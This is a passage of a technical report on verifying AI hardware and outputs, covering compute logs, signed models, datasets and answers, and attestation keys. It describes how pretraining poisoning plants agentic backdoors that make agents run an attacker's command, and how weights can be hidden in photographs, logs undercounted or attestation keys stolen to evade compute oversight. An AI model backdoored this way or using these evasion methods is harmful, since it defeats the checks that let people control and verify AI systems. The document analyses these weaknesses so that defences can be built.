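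Each entry in the log needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a million sources take up about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. At 100 gigabytes per second, sending the log would take 0.3 milliseconds, which could still be a burden if the accelerators exchanged many short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices along the route could summarise groups of entries.

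When results leave while the accelerator is still working, a log sent at the start would soon be out of date. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for work that might happen during transmission. It stops the stream if the accelerator exceeds the allowance, and holds back incoming data until the stream has finished. Recipients take the maximum instead of adding, so the allowance causes a fixed error that does not accumulate.

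Even a correct log can leave out useful work. If 1,000 accelerators each try to solve a problem and only the one that succeeds sends its result, the recipient's log omits the 999 failed attempts. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this exception. The method also assumes that each interlock can count its accelerator's operations from performance counters, kernel code or power use.

### Data that arrive without a log

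For outside data, the interlock has no count to copy, so it records a hash and a size. Petrie and Aarne propose three ways to stop these entries from hiding earlier computation. An auditor can vouch for the data, the developer can prove that the data are old, or the system can admit small amounts without explanation and keep a tally.

An auditor would inspect the data, perhaps by tracing a random sample to its sources, and publish a hash that anyone could compare with the log. This would expose a developer who labelled a file of weights as photographs. A more careful developer could hide the weights inside real photographs by replacing the lowest bit of each eight-bit colour value, a change too small to see. One terabyte of uncompressed pictures could then carry 125 gigabytes, more than enough for a model of 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each. An auditor who compared the pictures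 with the originals would find the change.

Text written by an earlier model is harder to deal with, because it passes on some of the benefit of the earlier computation without containing any weights, and it may read like human writing. An auditor therefore has to check the sources, which takes more work and may be impossible if the developer is the only source.

Proof of age avoids these judgements. An auditor who recorded a file's hash three months ago can confirm that the file existed then, without knowing its contents. A hash in the history of a public blockchain would serve the same purpose without an auditor. A developer cannot record the hash of results before computing them, so each restart from an earlier run has to wait until the hash of that run's results is old enough.

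Suppose each run must stop at 10²⁶ operations and outside data must be at least three months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would require ten restarts and at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine waits between them, though, so the minimum is 27 months plus the time for the runs. Either delay would be a severe handicap in a race between companies or states. However, the developer could use the chips for other work during each wait, so laundering would delay the developer but not necessarily waste much computing power.

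A three-month wait is impossible for a user's prompt or today's news. A much shorter delay might be enough to hinder two clusters that secretly share one training run, because they would need to exchange results constantly. Petrie and Aarne think that even a delay of seconds could slow the training meaningfully. The interlock could impose the delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the incoming data.

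The remaining option is to let in small amounts of outside data and measure how much enters. With an allowance of one gigabyte per run, a developer could bring in only a hundredth of the 100-billion-parameter model above. But a public chatbot would need an allowance too large to keep such a model out. If each of the 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's hypothetical fleet contained four kilobytes, the total would be 68 terabytes a day, nearly 700 times the size of that model. Even a small allowance could let in valuable data, since a few megabytes of solved problems may have taken an enormous amount of computation to produce.

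Proof of age seems the strongest of these defences against laundering, because it depends on a date instead of an opinion about the contents. It does not show that the data are safe, since a malicious file can be as old as a harmless one.

### Signed models and datasets

Data are easier to trace to their source if the publisher has signed them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common format for signing AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher's software hashes every file in a release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer that turns text into tokens, and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher then signs the whole manifest once.

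Publishers can sign with their existing keys and certificates or through Sigstore, a service that links signatures to online identities and records them in a public log. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore because publishers then have no long-term signing key to protect.

If a publisher signs only a model's weights, an attacker can still alter the model's behaviour through the unsigned templates that software wraps around a user's prompt. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some of the files, and other people later change the templates. Signing the full release and checking it when the model runs prevents this attack.

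Adoption has begun with the sites that distribute models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Maruseac described similar work with Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle's software signs a model during upload, and its servers verify the signature.

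Maruseac gave two examples of why models need signatures: malicious copies of Meta's Llama models uploaded by other people, and interns who sabotaged one another's training runs. A signature helps against the copies only if the user checks that it belongs to Meta, because an impostor can sign a model too. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and JAX, the programs many developers use to run models, will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails the check. For now, users have to run the check themselves or trust that the website hosting the model has done it.

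Dataset signing is further behind. The 2025 specification allows a signed bundle to include datasets, but Maruseac still described signing them as future work in July 2026. OpenSSF also plans signed records of which data went into which model. Even if a publisher had signed bad data by mistake, investigators could use these records to find every model trained on it.

Signatures would already prevent one known attack on datasets. Some publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites research showing that an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and change what it serves. If the publisher had signed a hash of the original contents, the replacement would not match it.

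Gan and Ghodsi built software that performs these checks on the accelerator as data is loaded. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, and their method was up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets. Like Chantasantitam and colleagues, they handle shuffled training data by summing hashes, which gives the same result in any order. Because training usually mixes datasets from several publishers, the software also labels every record with its source and keeps a separate sum for each publisher.

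However, the software can compare a sum with the publisher's signature only after the last batch, when the model has trained on all the data. If the check fails, the developer may have to discard the run. If the publisher instead signed a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes ending in a single one, the software could verify each record before using it, but every record would need several extra hashes as proof.

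### Signed photographs

A sensor can sign its data at the moment of capture, before anyone else handles it. Camera makers have started doing this with C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity's standard for attaching signed provenance records to images. Nikon added C2PA to the Z6III camera through a firmware update in August 2025, and offers the service mainly to news organisations and photographers who need to defend their pictures against claims that they are fake.

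The signatures soon proved unreliable. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several images, including one from a camera without C2PA, and sign the result as authentic. This did not require a leaked signing key, because the camera's software approved an image it should have rejected.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that cameras that had not reconnected to Nikon's online service kept signing pictures. Online verification tools accepted these pictures because the tools did not check for revoked certificates by default.

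The verification software can also have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (August 2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, describes faulty certificate checks in Adobe's C2PA software. A data centre that accepted signed photographs would therefore need up-to-date revocation lists and software as well as the cameras' public keys.

Even a camera with no flaws can only sign a record of the light that reaches its sensor. If someone photographs a fake picture on a good screen, the signature will be valid. A signed temperature reading will also be valid if someone has put the thermometer next to a heater. Signed capture is still useful evidence because it forces a forger to stage something in front of a real device, but whoever uses the data has to judge whether that would be difficult.

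### Correctly signed and already poisoned

A publisher may also sign data that an attacker has already poisoned by adding examples meant to change how a model behaves. An intermediary will then have no reason to reject the file, because the publisher is real, the signature is valid and the file has not changed since it was signed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measured how little poisoned data this requires. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it malicious, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The malicious text was meant to make an agent run the attacker's command whenever a particular trigger appeared in its input.

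When the trigger was an ordinary-looking piece of text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's figure was only 10.5 per cent. These figures are higher than the chance that any one attempt succeeds, because one success in 32 was enough to count, but they are still alarming for an agent that meets the same trigger many times.

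Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one. None of the poisoned models produced the attacker's command on a standard set of clean prompts. The attack still had some success with the largest model when only 0.0005 per cent of the training text was malicious.

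These numbers make it hard for an auditor to find poisoned documents by random sampling. By the same arithmetic as for Cankaya's audits, if 0.0005 per cent of the data is poisoned and the poisoned documents are about as long as the others, the auditor would need to sample about 600,000 documents for a 95 per cent chance of including a poisoned one. The auditor would also have to recognise the poison. A larger corpus may not reduce the danger either, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number of malicious examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the amount of training data.

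Hu and colleagues put the malicious documents directly into the corpus, so they did not test whether an attacker could get them there through the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that some would get through. It estimates that text planted in public comments has a 0.15 per cent chance of inclusion across Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for training. That could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to a modern corpus (0.067 per cent).

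Filters for low-quality text do little to keep out poisoned documents. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested published poisoning attacks on reproductions of developers' filters and found that malicious documents passed at about the same rate as clean ones. It also found that FineWeb, the public corpus that Hu and colleagues used, contained a page from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of worthless pages. The paper recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from. Checking the source can exclude anonymous comments and show whom to investigate afterwards, but it cannot protect a developer from a trusted publisher who collected the comments and signed them along with everything else.

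### From the signed file to the running program

Good data can also be tampered with after they reach the machine. The host's operating system usually fetches a file and passes it to the protected program, so a malicious host could add, change or reorder inputs on the way. Attestation at start-up will not reveal this. *EXIA*, a February 2026 security conference paper by Huang, Kao and colleagues, proposes External-Input Attestation, which records everything that enters a protected program from outside while it runs.

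They place a small measuring component in a more privileged part of the trusted execution environment than the program itself. It hashes each input before the program can read it and combines the result with the record so far. In simplified form, for the i-th input eᵢ,

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁, H(eᵢ))

The program's answer comes back with the final value of M. The user's software calculates the same chain from the inputs the user sent, and the user rejects the answer if the two values differ.

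The chain also reveals a change in the order of inputs. If a user tells a database to insert a record and then delete it, the record should be gone. If the host reverses the two commands, the deletion finds nothing and the record remains, although both commands are authentic. The sum of hashes used for shuffled training data would not reveal this, because it is the same in either order.

Measuring an input before use matters because the input may be designed to take over the program. If it does, the malicious input is already in the record, and the program cannot alter the component that keeps the record. Huang and colleagues wrote two vulnerable test programs, one open to a buffer overflow (input that spills into neighbouring memory) and the other to the use of memory the host had already released. Their design handled both by forcing all inputs through the measured channel.

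The host might also try to change an input after the component has hashed it. In the version for AMD processors, the component copies the input to a page of memory that the host cannot reach. In the version for Penglai, an experimental system for open-design RISC-V processors, the host loses access to the page before the component hashes it. To stop replays, the AMD version sets a flag on each newly hashed input. When the program reads an input, it stops if the flag is missing and otherwise clears it.

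Huang and colleagues argue that encrypted connections and signed files cannot replace this record. Researchers have found memory errors in TLS software that runs inside protected environments, and a malicious host could exploit one to take over the connection without the user noticing. With a complete record of inputs, the user would at least see that something unexpected had arrived.

The main limitation is that the verifier must know all the inputs to calculate the expected value. This is possible with a public training dataset or when the verifier is the machine's only user. It is not possible for one customer of a chatbot that serves thousands of others, or for a regulator if the developer keeps its training data secret. Even when the verifier knows the inputs, a matching record shows only that the program received the expected data, which may already have been poisoned.

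The reported overhead is low, but it was measured on small models running on CPUs. For training, it was 0.80 to 5.89 per cent with LeNet-5, an early image classifier, and 0.47 per cent with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which ran on an emulated processor. For answering queries with LeNet-5, it reached 18.30 per cent when the model handled them one at a time. On the AMD system, hashing each four-kilobyte page took 1.51 milliseconds, or about 2.7 megabytes per second. The H100's PCIe link is about 47,000 times faster, so an accelerator would need a very different implementation.

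External-Input Attestation covers data as they enter the program, while Gan and Ghodsi verify models and datasets as they arrive in the accelerator's memory. Neither guarantees that the data stay unchanged until the accelerator uses them. Gan and Ghodsi explicitly assume that nobody tampers with data after loading. That assumption is doubtful, since *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker could flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA accelerator and reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80 per cent, and *GPUThor* (2026) extends such attacks to accelerators with error-correcting memory. An operator can periodically rehash the weights to look for changes, but a prompt or training batch is often gone before the next check, and the accelerator may already have used the altered version.

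## What does a signed output tell the person who receives it?

The recipient sees only an answer and perhaps a signature, even if every input reached the accelerator intact. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a hosted language model for the highest safe daily dose of a drug, and it replies "4 grams". A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed a particular string of bits. Anything else the pharmacist can conclude depends on what was in that string and who controls the key.

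### A signed answer, field by field

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for signing single answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document open to discussion, and not an adopted standard. A program in a trusted execution environment issues one receipt per answer, typically smaller than a kilobyte. In simplified form, the receipt is

R = Sign(sk; H(answer), H(question), H(model), H(attestation report), software measurements, N, t)

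Here sk is the program's private key, N is the pharmacist's nonce and t is the time. The recipient obtains the attestation report separately, along with the certificates that link it to a real device. Each field prevents a different deception:

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the answer | Anyone could attach the signature to another answer, such as "8 grams" |
| Hash of the question | The answer could be the dose for an adult when the pharmacist asked about a child |
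| Hash of the model | The operator could use a smaller, cheaper model |
| Measurements of the software | The key could belong to a program that signs whatever the operator gives it |
| Nonce | The operator could resend last year's answer to the same question |
| Time | A later reader could not tell whether the answer was older than a safety warning about the drug |
| Device certificate | Anyone could create a key on a laptop and fill in all the other fields |

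IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft format, points out that a public key included in the receipt establishes only the receipt's integrity, not who issued it. Including the key therefore doesn't make up for a missing certificate.

Some of these fields cover less than their names suggest. The model hash identifies the stored files, but the program may run the model with less precise numbers and report the same hash. The question hash covers the request as the program defines it, which may differ from the text that reaches the model. If the approved software adds hidden instructions after hashing the request, the hash will still match. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version could have separate hashes for the user's question, the operator's standing instructions, any retrieved documents and tool results.

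In a conversation, the answer also depends on earlier messages. According to Asokan, the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built includes the accelerator's own attestation and a separate hash of the conversation history.

### The recipient's checks

A receipt is useful only if somebody checks it. The following order is adapted from Tsyrulnikov's procedure:

1. Check the format and the signature before interpreting any of the fields.
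2. Confirm that all the required fields are present and that there are no unknown ones.
3. Hash the question sent and the answer received, and compare both with the receipt.
4. Compare the nonce with the one sent, check that the time is recent, and reject any receipt whose identifier has appeared before.
5. Compare the model hash with the one that the model's publisher announced.
6. Obtain the attestation report, compare its hash with the receipt, and follow its certificates to the hardware maker's root. Reject the receipt if the maker has revoked any of them.
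7. Confirm that the report contains the public key used in step 1.
8. Compare the measurements in the receipt with those in the report, then with a list of approved software. Reject a machine that is in debug mode or has outdated firmware.

A recipient who stops after step 5 has a signed log entry that may have come from an ordinary computer. Skipping only step 7 is also dangerous, because an attacker who has extracted the signing key could put the hash of another machine's genuine report in the receipt.

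Step 8 can go wrong on Intel's TDX machines, because the measurements that identify the application are optional in Tsyrulnikov's format. A dishonest program could leave them out and include only the platform's measurements, all of which would match. The recipient therefore has to require the application's measurements as well.

Revocation is harder to handle for old answers. If the maker revokes a certificate today, the pharmacist needs to know whether last month's answer came before or after the key was stolen. The pharmacist can't rely on the time in the receipt, because the program supplies it and a thief with the key can enter any date. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, even an honest program gets its time from the host's clock. A public log that records when each receipt arrives would help, since a thief could not add a receipt to last month's log. But the log would not show when the computation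 took place or reveal receipts that nobody submitted.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

The pharmacist might draw any of four conclusions from a signed answer, each more ambitious than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond a valid signature |
|---|---|
| This device sent the answer | An unrevoked certificate for the key, and good reason to think that the key never left the device |
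| Nobody has changed it since | A match between the signed hash and the recipient's own hash of the answer |
| Named software produced it | An attestation report that contains the key and matches approved software |
| The named model produced it from these inputs | Evidence that the software loaded that model, gave it this question and signed the result |

The last claim is much harder to establish than the others. A program could hash the question, ignore it, return a prepared answer and sign the correct hashes of both. Tsyrulnikov states that the two hashes do not prove that the answer is the model's output for that question. The recipient must either trust the program's code, which an expert can inspect and the attestation can identify, or have somebody repeat the computation.

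Tsyrulnikov also sorts the receipt's 18 possible fields by how a recipient can confirm them. The recipient has to trust the program for twelve, including the time, the model's name and the memory used. They can compare four with something they already know, such as the nonce or the original question. To confirm the remaining two, the software measurements and the hash of the attestation report, they need the report itself.

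One of the twelve fields, the security mode, can be either "production" or "evaluation". A recipient making real decisions should reject any receipt marked "evaluation". The "production" mark alone should not earn trust, because a dishonest program would use it too. For the same reason, the working group behind the underlying standard removed a similar field in which devices rated their own security.

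The format also covers only the CPU's side of the machine. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has issued receipts on a server with an H100, but they provide no evidence that the H100 was in protected mode. Cyntrisec's software currently supports the third claim only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On Intel TDX, the report named in the receipt dates from start-up and does not contain the signing key, so under the draft's rules the receipt counts only as a signed log entry. The recipient therefore cannot assume that every receipt supports the third claim.

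Recomputation could support the fourth claim. Tsyrulnikov considers adding the random seed and temperature to a later version, but expects recipients could not use them to verify an answer because accelerators do not reproduce results exactly. Cankaya's bit-for-bit reproductions, described earlier, suggest this is too pessimistic for at least some models. A receipt that also recorded the chip, software versions and batch size would give an auditor much of what they need to repeat the computation.

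### Signing an answer before it is complete

Chatbots usually send answers a few words at a time, but a program cannot hash the whole answer until the answer is complete, so the user may read and act on the text before the signature arrives. If the connection breaks partway through, the user may never get a usable signature. *TEE Verification*, documentation from NanoGPT, which resells access to AI models, warns that an interrupted stream usually has no receipt, and that any receipt it does have will not match what the user received.

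A chain of hashes, like the one that External-Input Attestation uses for inputs, would let the user verify the answer as it arrives. If mᵢ is the i-th piece of the answer, the program computes

h₀ = H(question, N), hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

and signs the latest hash from time to time. Each signature covers everything up to that point, in order. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, signing after every 50 would take 20 signatures. At 64 bytes each, the size in Tsyrulnikov's format, they would add only 1,280 bytes. The last signature also needs to cover a marker for the end of the answer. Otherwise, an attacker could cut off a final warning such as "unless the patient has liver disease", and the shortened answer would appear complete.

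A flexHEG interlock sends its record of past computation before the data, so Petrie and Aarne add to the record the allowance for further work that was described earlier. Suppose the accelerator has performed 5,000 operations when an answer begins, and the allowance is 500. The record gives 5,500, and the interlock stops the answer if the count goes above that. The recipient therefore has an upper limit from the first word of the answer. A record sent at the end would give the exact count, but only after the recipient had received the answer.

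The rule that incoming data must wait until the stream has finished may work between accelerators in a training run, but it would be awkward for a chatbot, because an accelerator serving many users is nearly always partway through an answer. New questions could be stuck in the interlock. One remedy would be to treat each short piece of an answer as a separate stream with its own record, and admit new questions between pieces.

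Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a signed certificate with the detailed log to data that leave the system for good. A total would be shorter but less useful. Suppose a developer combines two datasets, each with a certified total of 10²⁵ operations. The combined total is 2 × 10²⁵ if the work was separate, but it may be close to 10²⁵ if the same computation contributed to both. Only the individual entries show whether the work overlapped. They also show how many accelerators took part and how much work each did, which a developer may not want to disclose to every recipient.

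### Services that sign their answers

Several companies already sign individual responses. They differ in what they sign and, more importantly, in who holds the key.

Phala's signature comes from a gateway, a protected server that passes requests to the machines running the models. Phala's *Receipts and sessions* says the gateway issues a receipt for each response and signs the receipt with an Ed25519 key listed in the gateway's attestation report. The receipt contains hashes and other facts about the exchange, but not the text of the prompt.

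According to Phala's field list, the receipt has separate hashes for the request the gateway received, the request it forwarded, the response it got back, and the response it returned. Comparing the two request hashes and the two response hashes shows whether the gateway changed anything. The receipt also records whether the gateway verified the machine it forwarded the request to, which Phala calls the upstream. Phala's example identifies the model by name, "z-ai/glm-5.3", so the receipt alone is weaker evidence about the model than a hash of its weights would be.

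The signature makes the gateway accountable for its record of what happened, but that record could still be wrong. To check the upstream machine independently, the user must retrieve the evidence that the gateway saved about it. Phala's *Verify a Response* says that what this evidence covers varies by provider, and that ordinary client software does none of these checks. Users need Phala's verification library or its proxy program, and the proxy checks receipts only after delivering the answer.

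Even a successful check may not identify the software. Phala's *TypeScript SDK* says that, unless the user supplies a list of approved releases, the check establishes only that the measured software ran in a genuine TDX machine, not that Phala reviewed that release.

NEAR AI's *near-ai-cloud* describes a signature for each chat message, which the user can retrieve any time after the response is complete. The signer's address must match the one in the model's attestation, which covers both the CPU and the GPU. A user who checks that the addresses match does not have to rely on a gateway's description of the machine behind it.

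Phala used a similar arrangement before. In the older design described in Phala's *Confidential AI API*, the service signed every answer with an attested session key of the kind described earlier. Phala still offers an older form of signature that covers only

H(request) : H(response)

The signature shows which response belongs to which request, but the signed text contains no model hash, time or separate nonce. The user has to get information about the model and software from elsewhere.

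The pharmacist may need to defend a decision months later, so it also matters how long the evidence lasts. NanoGPT found that receipts from RedPill, one of the services it uses, were gone within a day. It advises customers to save receipts as soon as the answer ends.

OpenGradient also signs inside a protected environment but publishes the keys in a registry on a blockchain. *Verify Attestation* treats this registry as the recipient's trust anchor, so the recipient's check depends on who can add keys and what evidence they must provide. Cohere, a developer of language models, offers a response certificate too. *Verifying deployment* recommends that customers base decisions about trust on their own software's checks and use the results shown in Cohere's app only for review.

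According to EigenCloud's *Verify Signature*, the operator signs a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. Because the key belongs to the operator, the signature proves only that the operator vouches for this information. It would still be valid if the operator had run a cheaper model and signed the name of a better one. The documentation nevertheless claims that a valid signature proves that the model, prompt and output are authentic.

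The format that EigenCloud describes also joins the four parts without separators, which is a weakness because the signed text does not show where the prompt ends and the output begins. Suppose the prompt is "Is 8 grams safe? " and the output is "Not safe". Someone could move the word "Not" to the end of the prompt and present "safe" as the output, and the joined text would be identical. Putting the length of each part before it would prevent this, as Tsyrulnikov does when combining a signing key with other data in an Intel report.

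The descriptions of these services come mostly from the companies that sell them. They are good evidence that signing individual answers is practical, but much weaker evidence that customers can rely on the strongest claims. Of the services described here, NEAR AI's links an answer to a protected machine most convincingly, because the signer has to match the model's attestation.

### Content Credentials and legal marking duties

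Images and videos need signatures that travel with the file, because most people who see them never contacted the machine that made them. "Content Credentials" is the public name for the C2PA records used in cameras. The software that creates or edits a file records facts about it, such as the program used and the changes made. It then adds a hash of the content and signs the record. An editing program can add a new record that refers to the previous one.

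The signer of an AI-generated picture is usually the company's application or online service, not the AI chip. The signature supports a claim such as "this company's service issued this picture", but it does not normally include an attestation of the machine or a hash of the model's weights. Such a signature is enough for a newspaper checking whether a picture came from an AI service, but not for a regulator who suspects the company of lying.

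The records are also easy to lose. When OpenAI began attaching them to generated images in 2024, it warned that most social media platforms removed such metadata and that taking a screenshot would too. A watermark hidden in the picture can survive some of these changes, but it carries less information and may need special software to read.

The two main laws on marking AI output require some marking, but neither requires a chip to sign anything. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. This applies from August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed until the same month, applies to providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must include hidden information that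 identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. A provider could meet much of this with a signature from an ordinary server. These laws may make signed outputs more common, but they do little to show which model ran on which hardware.

### Removed signatures and edited answers

Anyone who copies an answer can leave out its signature, so the recipient cannot conclude that an unsigned answer is fake, or that an unsigned picture came from a camera. A missing signature is informative only if the recipient knows that the sender signs everything. A hospital could set its software to reject unsigned answers from its chosen service, but nobody can apply such a rule to the whole internet.

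An operator can also choose which signed answers to show. Tsyrulnikov's receipts have sequence numbers, so an auditor who sees numbers 41 and 43 may suspect that 42 is missing. But the count restarts whenever the program does, a dishonest program can enter any number, and an auditor can't tell from the sequence whether receipts were left off the end. An auditor needs an independent record, such as the hashes from Cankaya's network taps, to find out whether the operator has disclosed everything.

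Honest changes also break the link, because the text has a different hash once the pharmacist corrects a spelling mistake or copies one sentence into a patient's file. Phala's check requires the exact bytes of the response, including the formatting between the pieces of a streamed answer, so software that saves only the visible words would make later verification impossible. The pharmacist can keep the original beside the edited version, but a reader then has to judge whether the edit changed the meaning.

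### What receipts reveal about their users

Anyone who guesses the text behind a hash in a receipt can confirm the guess, as with hashes from a network tap. An outsider who knows that the request had a fixed form and named one of 10,000 drugs needs at most 10,000 guesses. Tsyrulnikov also suggests adding secret random data before hashing, but an auditor who has the original question then needs that data to check it.

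The signing key creates another privacy problem, because anyone who sees several receipts with the same key can tell that they came from the same program. If a small clinic has its own server, the receipts could reveal how often and when the clinic uses the system. The program could use a different key for each recipient or change keys regularly, but each new key needs its own attestation. These measures would protect users from outsiders, but the service would still know who sent each request.

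### A signed mistake

An answer can be wrong even when the record of its origin is true. Suppose the pharmacist uses two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The first misreads a drug leaflet's maximum dose of 0.4 grams as 4 grams and signs its report. The second accurately summarises the report as "The maximum dose is 4 grams" and signs the summary.

The pharmacist confirms that both signatures are valid, both programs are approved, and the input hash in the second receipt matches the output hash in the first. The dose is still ten times too high. The second signature adds no support for the figure, because the second agent never saw the leaflet, but a reader who counts signatures might think that two systems had confirmed it.

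Tsyrulnikov's current format covers only single answers, but a future version could link them by including the previous receipt's hash in each new receipt. An investigator with the leaflet and the text of both reports could then trace the mistake to the first agent. To prevent the overdose, somebody would have to compare the figure with the leaflet before giving the drug.

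## Can the signing keys and the hardware be trusted?

All of the pharmacist's checks assume that the private key has never left its device. A thief who has copied the key can make signatures as valid as the device's own, and the pharmacist can't tell them apart by checking the signature, the certificate or the nonce.

A new standard for protecting model weights has the same weakness. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. As with NVIDIA's key server, the weights arrive encrypted, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. The machine's evidence also includes a transport key, which ties the release to that workload.

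A thief with a genuine attestation key could produce the same evidence on an ordinary computer, using the measurements of approved software and the thief's own transport key. The broker would then release the key to the weights. The developer can withdraw access later, but that doesn't help if the thief has already decrypted the weights. Help Net Security describes this as a sharp limit, and OPAQUE cites the research on physical attacks without claiming to have solved the problem.

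OPAQUE's public tests do not address it either. The 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the accelerator, so passing them shows that the code follows the standard but not that anyone's keys are safe. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

### What one stolen key is worth

The harm from a stolen key depends on which devices the recipient accepts. If a key broker accepts any genuine, up-to-date machine, a thief can use one key to impersonate any number of machines. A regulator with a register of chips can instead expect a report from one particular accelerator in one particular building. The stolen key then works only for that accelerator, and the regulator may notice if two reports from it arrive at once.

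A single false identity could make a flexHEG cluster greatly undercount computation. An impostor could feed in the results of an entire unregistered data centre with a log that listed almost no computation. The other interlocks would accept the log and copy it, so every later total would be too low.

The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the theft. The original key keeps working after a thief copies it, so the owner may not notice the theft.

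Recovery from a stolen key depends on which secret the thief has. An NVIDIA accelerator's attestation key depends partly on its firmware, so new firmware produces a new key and verifiers can reject the old version. But a thief who has the secret in the chip's fuses can calculate the new key too, so the chip can never again prove its identity. If an attack works on every chip of a model, revoking one chip's certificate achieves little, and revoking all of them would shut out every honest owner.

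### Keys read from the memory bus

Researchers showed in 2025 that stealing such keys can be cheap for anyone who can open the server. The Hacker News (2025) reports on three attacks disclosed within weeks of one another: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and the rest of the server, to observe or interfere with the memory traffic. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, which newer servers use.

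Intel and AMD encrypt this memory, but *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* traces all three attacks to the way they do it. The encryption is deterministic, which means that it uses no fresh nonce. For a value P at a given address, the CPU stores

C = E_K(address, P)

If the program writes the same value to the same address again, it produces the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot decrypt the ciphertext can still see that the value has been repeated, and can compare the ciphertext with those of known values.

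This is especially dangerous while the CPU is signing something. Intel's attestation key uses a signature scheme called ECDSA, in which the signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Here d is the private key, z comes from the hash of the message, n is a public constant and k is a secret number that the signer uses only once. Anyone who learns k for one signature can solve the equation for d. Patterns in the memory traffic can reveal enough about k to make this possible.

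Encryption with a fresh counter would hide the repetitions, but the CPU would have to store a counter for each block of memory. An 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication tag for every 64 bytes of data would increase the memory needed by a quarter. Manufacturers chose to avoid this overhead, and that choice is built into the hardware.

The equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than 1,000 dollars and included second-hand parts, according to CyberInsider. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, and that the attack takes three minutes. An outside hacker would find it hard to get both physical access and control of the kernel, but a dishonest operator already has both. Confidential computing is meant to protect against the operator.

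TEE.fail affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even with a feature that AMD added to hide ciphertext from software. The researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, said on the attack's website that some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, according to The Hacker News. A recipient who insisted on the latest firmware would therefore have accepted those keys.

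SecurityWeek reports that the stolen CPU keys also defeat NVIDIA's protected mode and let an attacker run AI workloads without protection. The attacker does not need a key from the accelerator, because only the CPU's report can be used to verify the driver. An attacker who forges that report can combine it with a genuine accelerator's report and use a driver that leaks the secrets. A design like Graphcore's, which did not rely on the host CPU, would not have this weakness.

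Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Both companies exclude such physical attacks from the protection they promise. That is reasonable if the customer trusts the cloud company's guards and mainly fears remote intruders. But it leaves a regulator with no technical defense against an owner who opens the server, and existing machines will probably remain exposed for as long as they are in use.

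### Attacks through software and links

Some attacks work without opening the server. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data. TDXdown and Heckler targeted TDX in 2024, and HyperTheft extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's CPUs used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls the CPU's instructions. An attacker could therefore make the CPU accept malicious microcode without stealing AMD's signing key.

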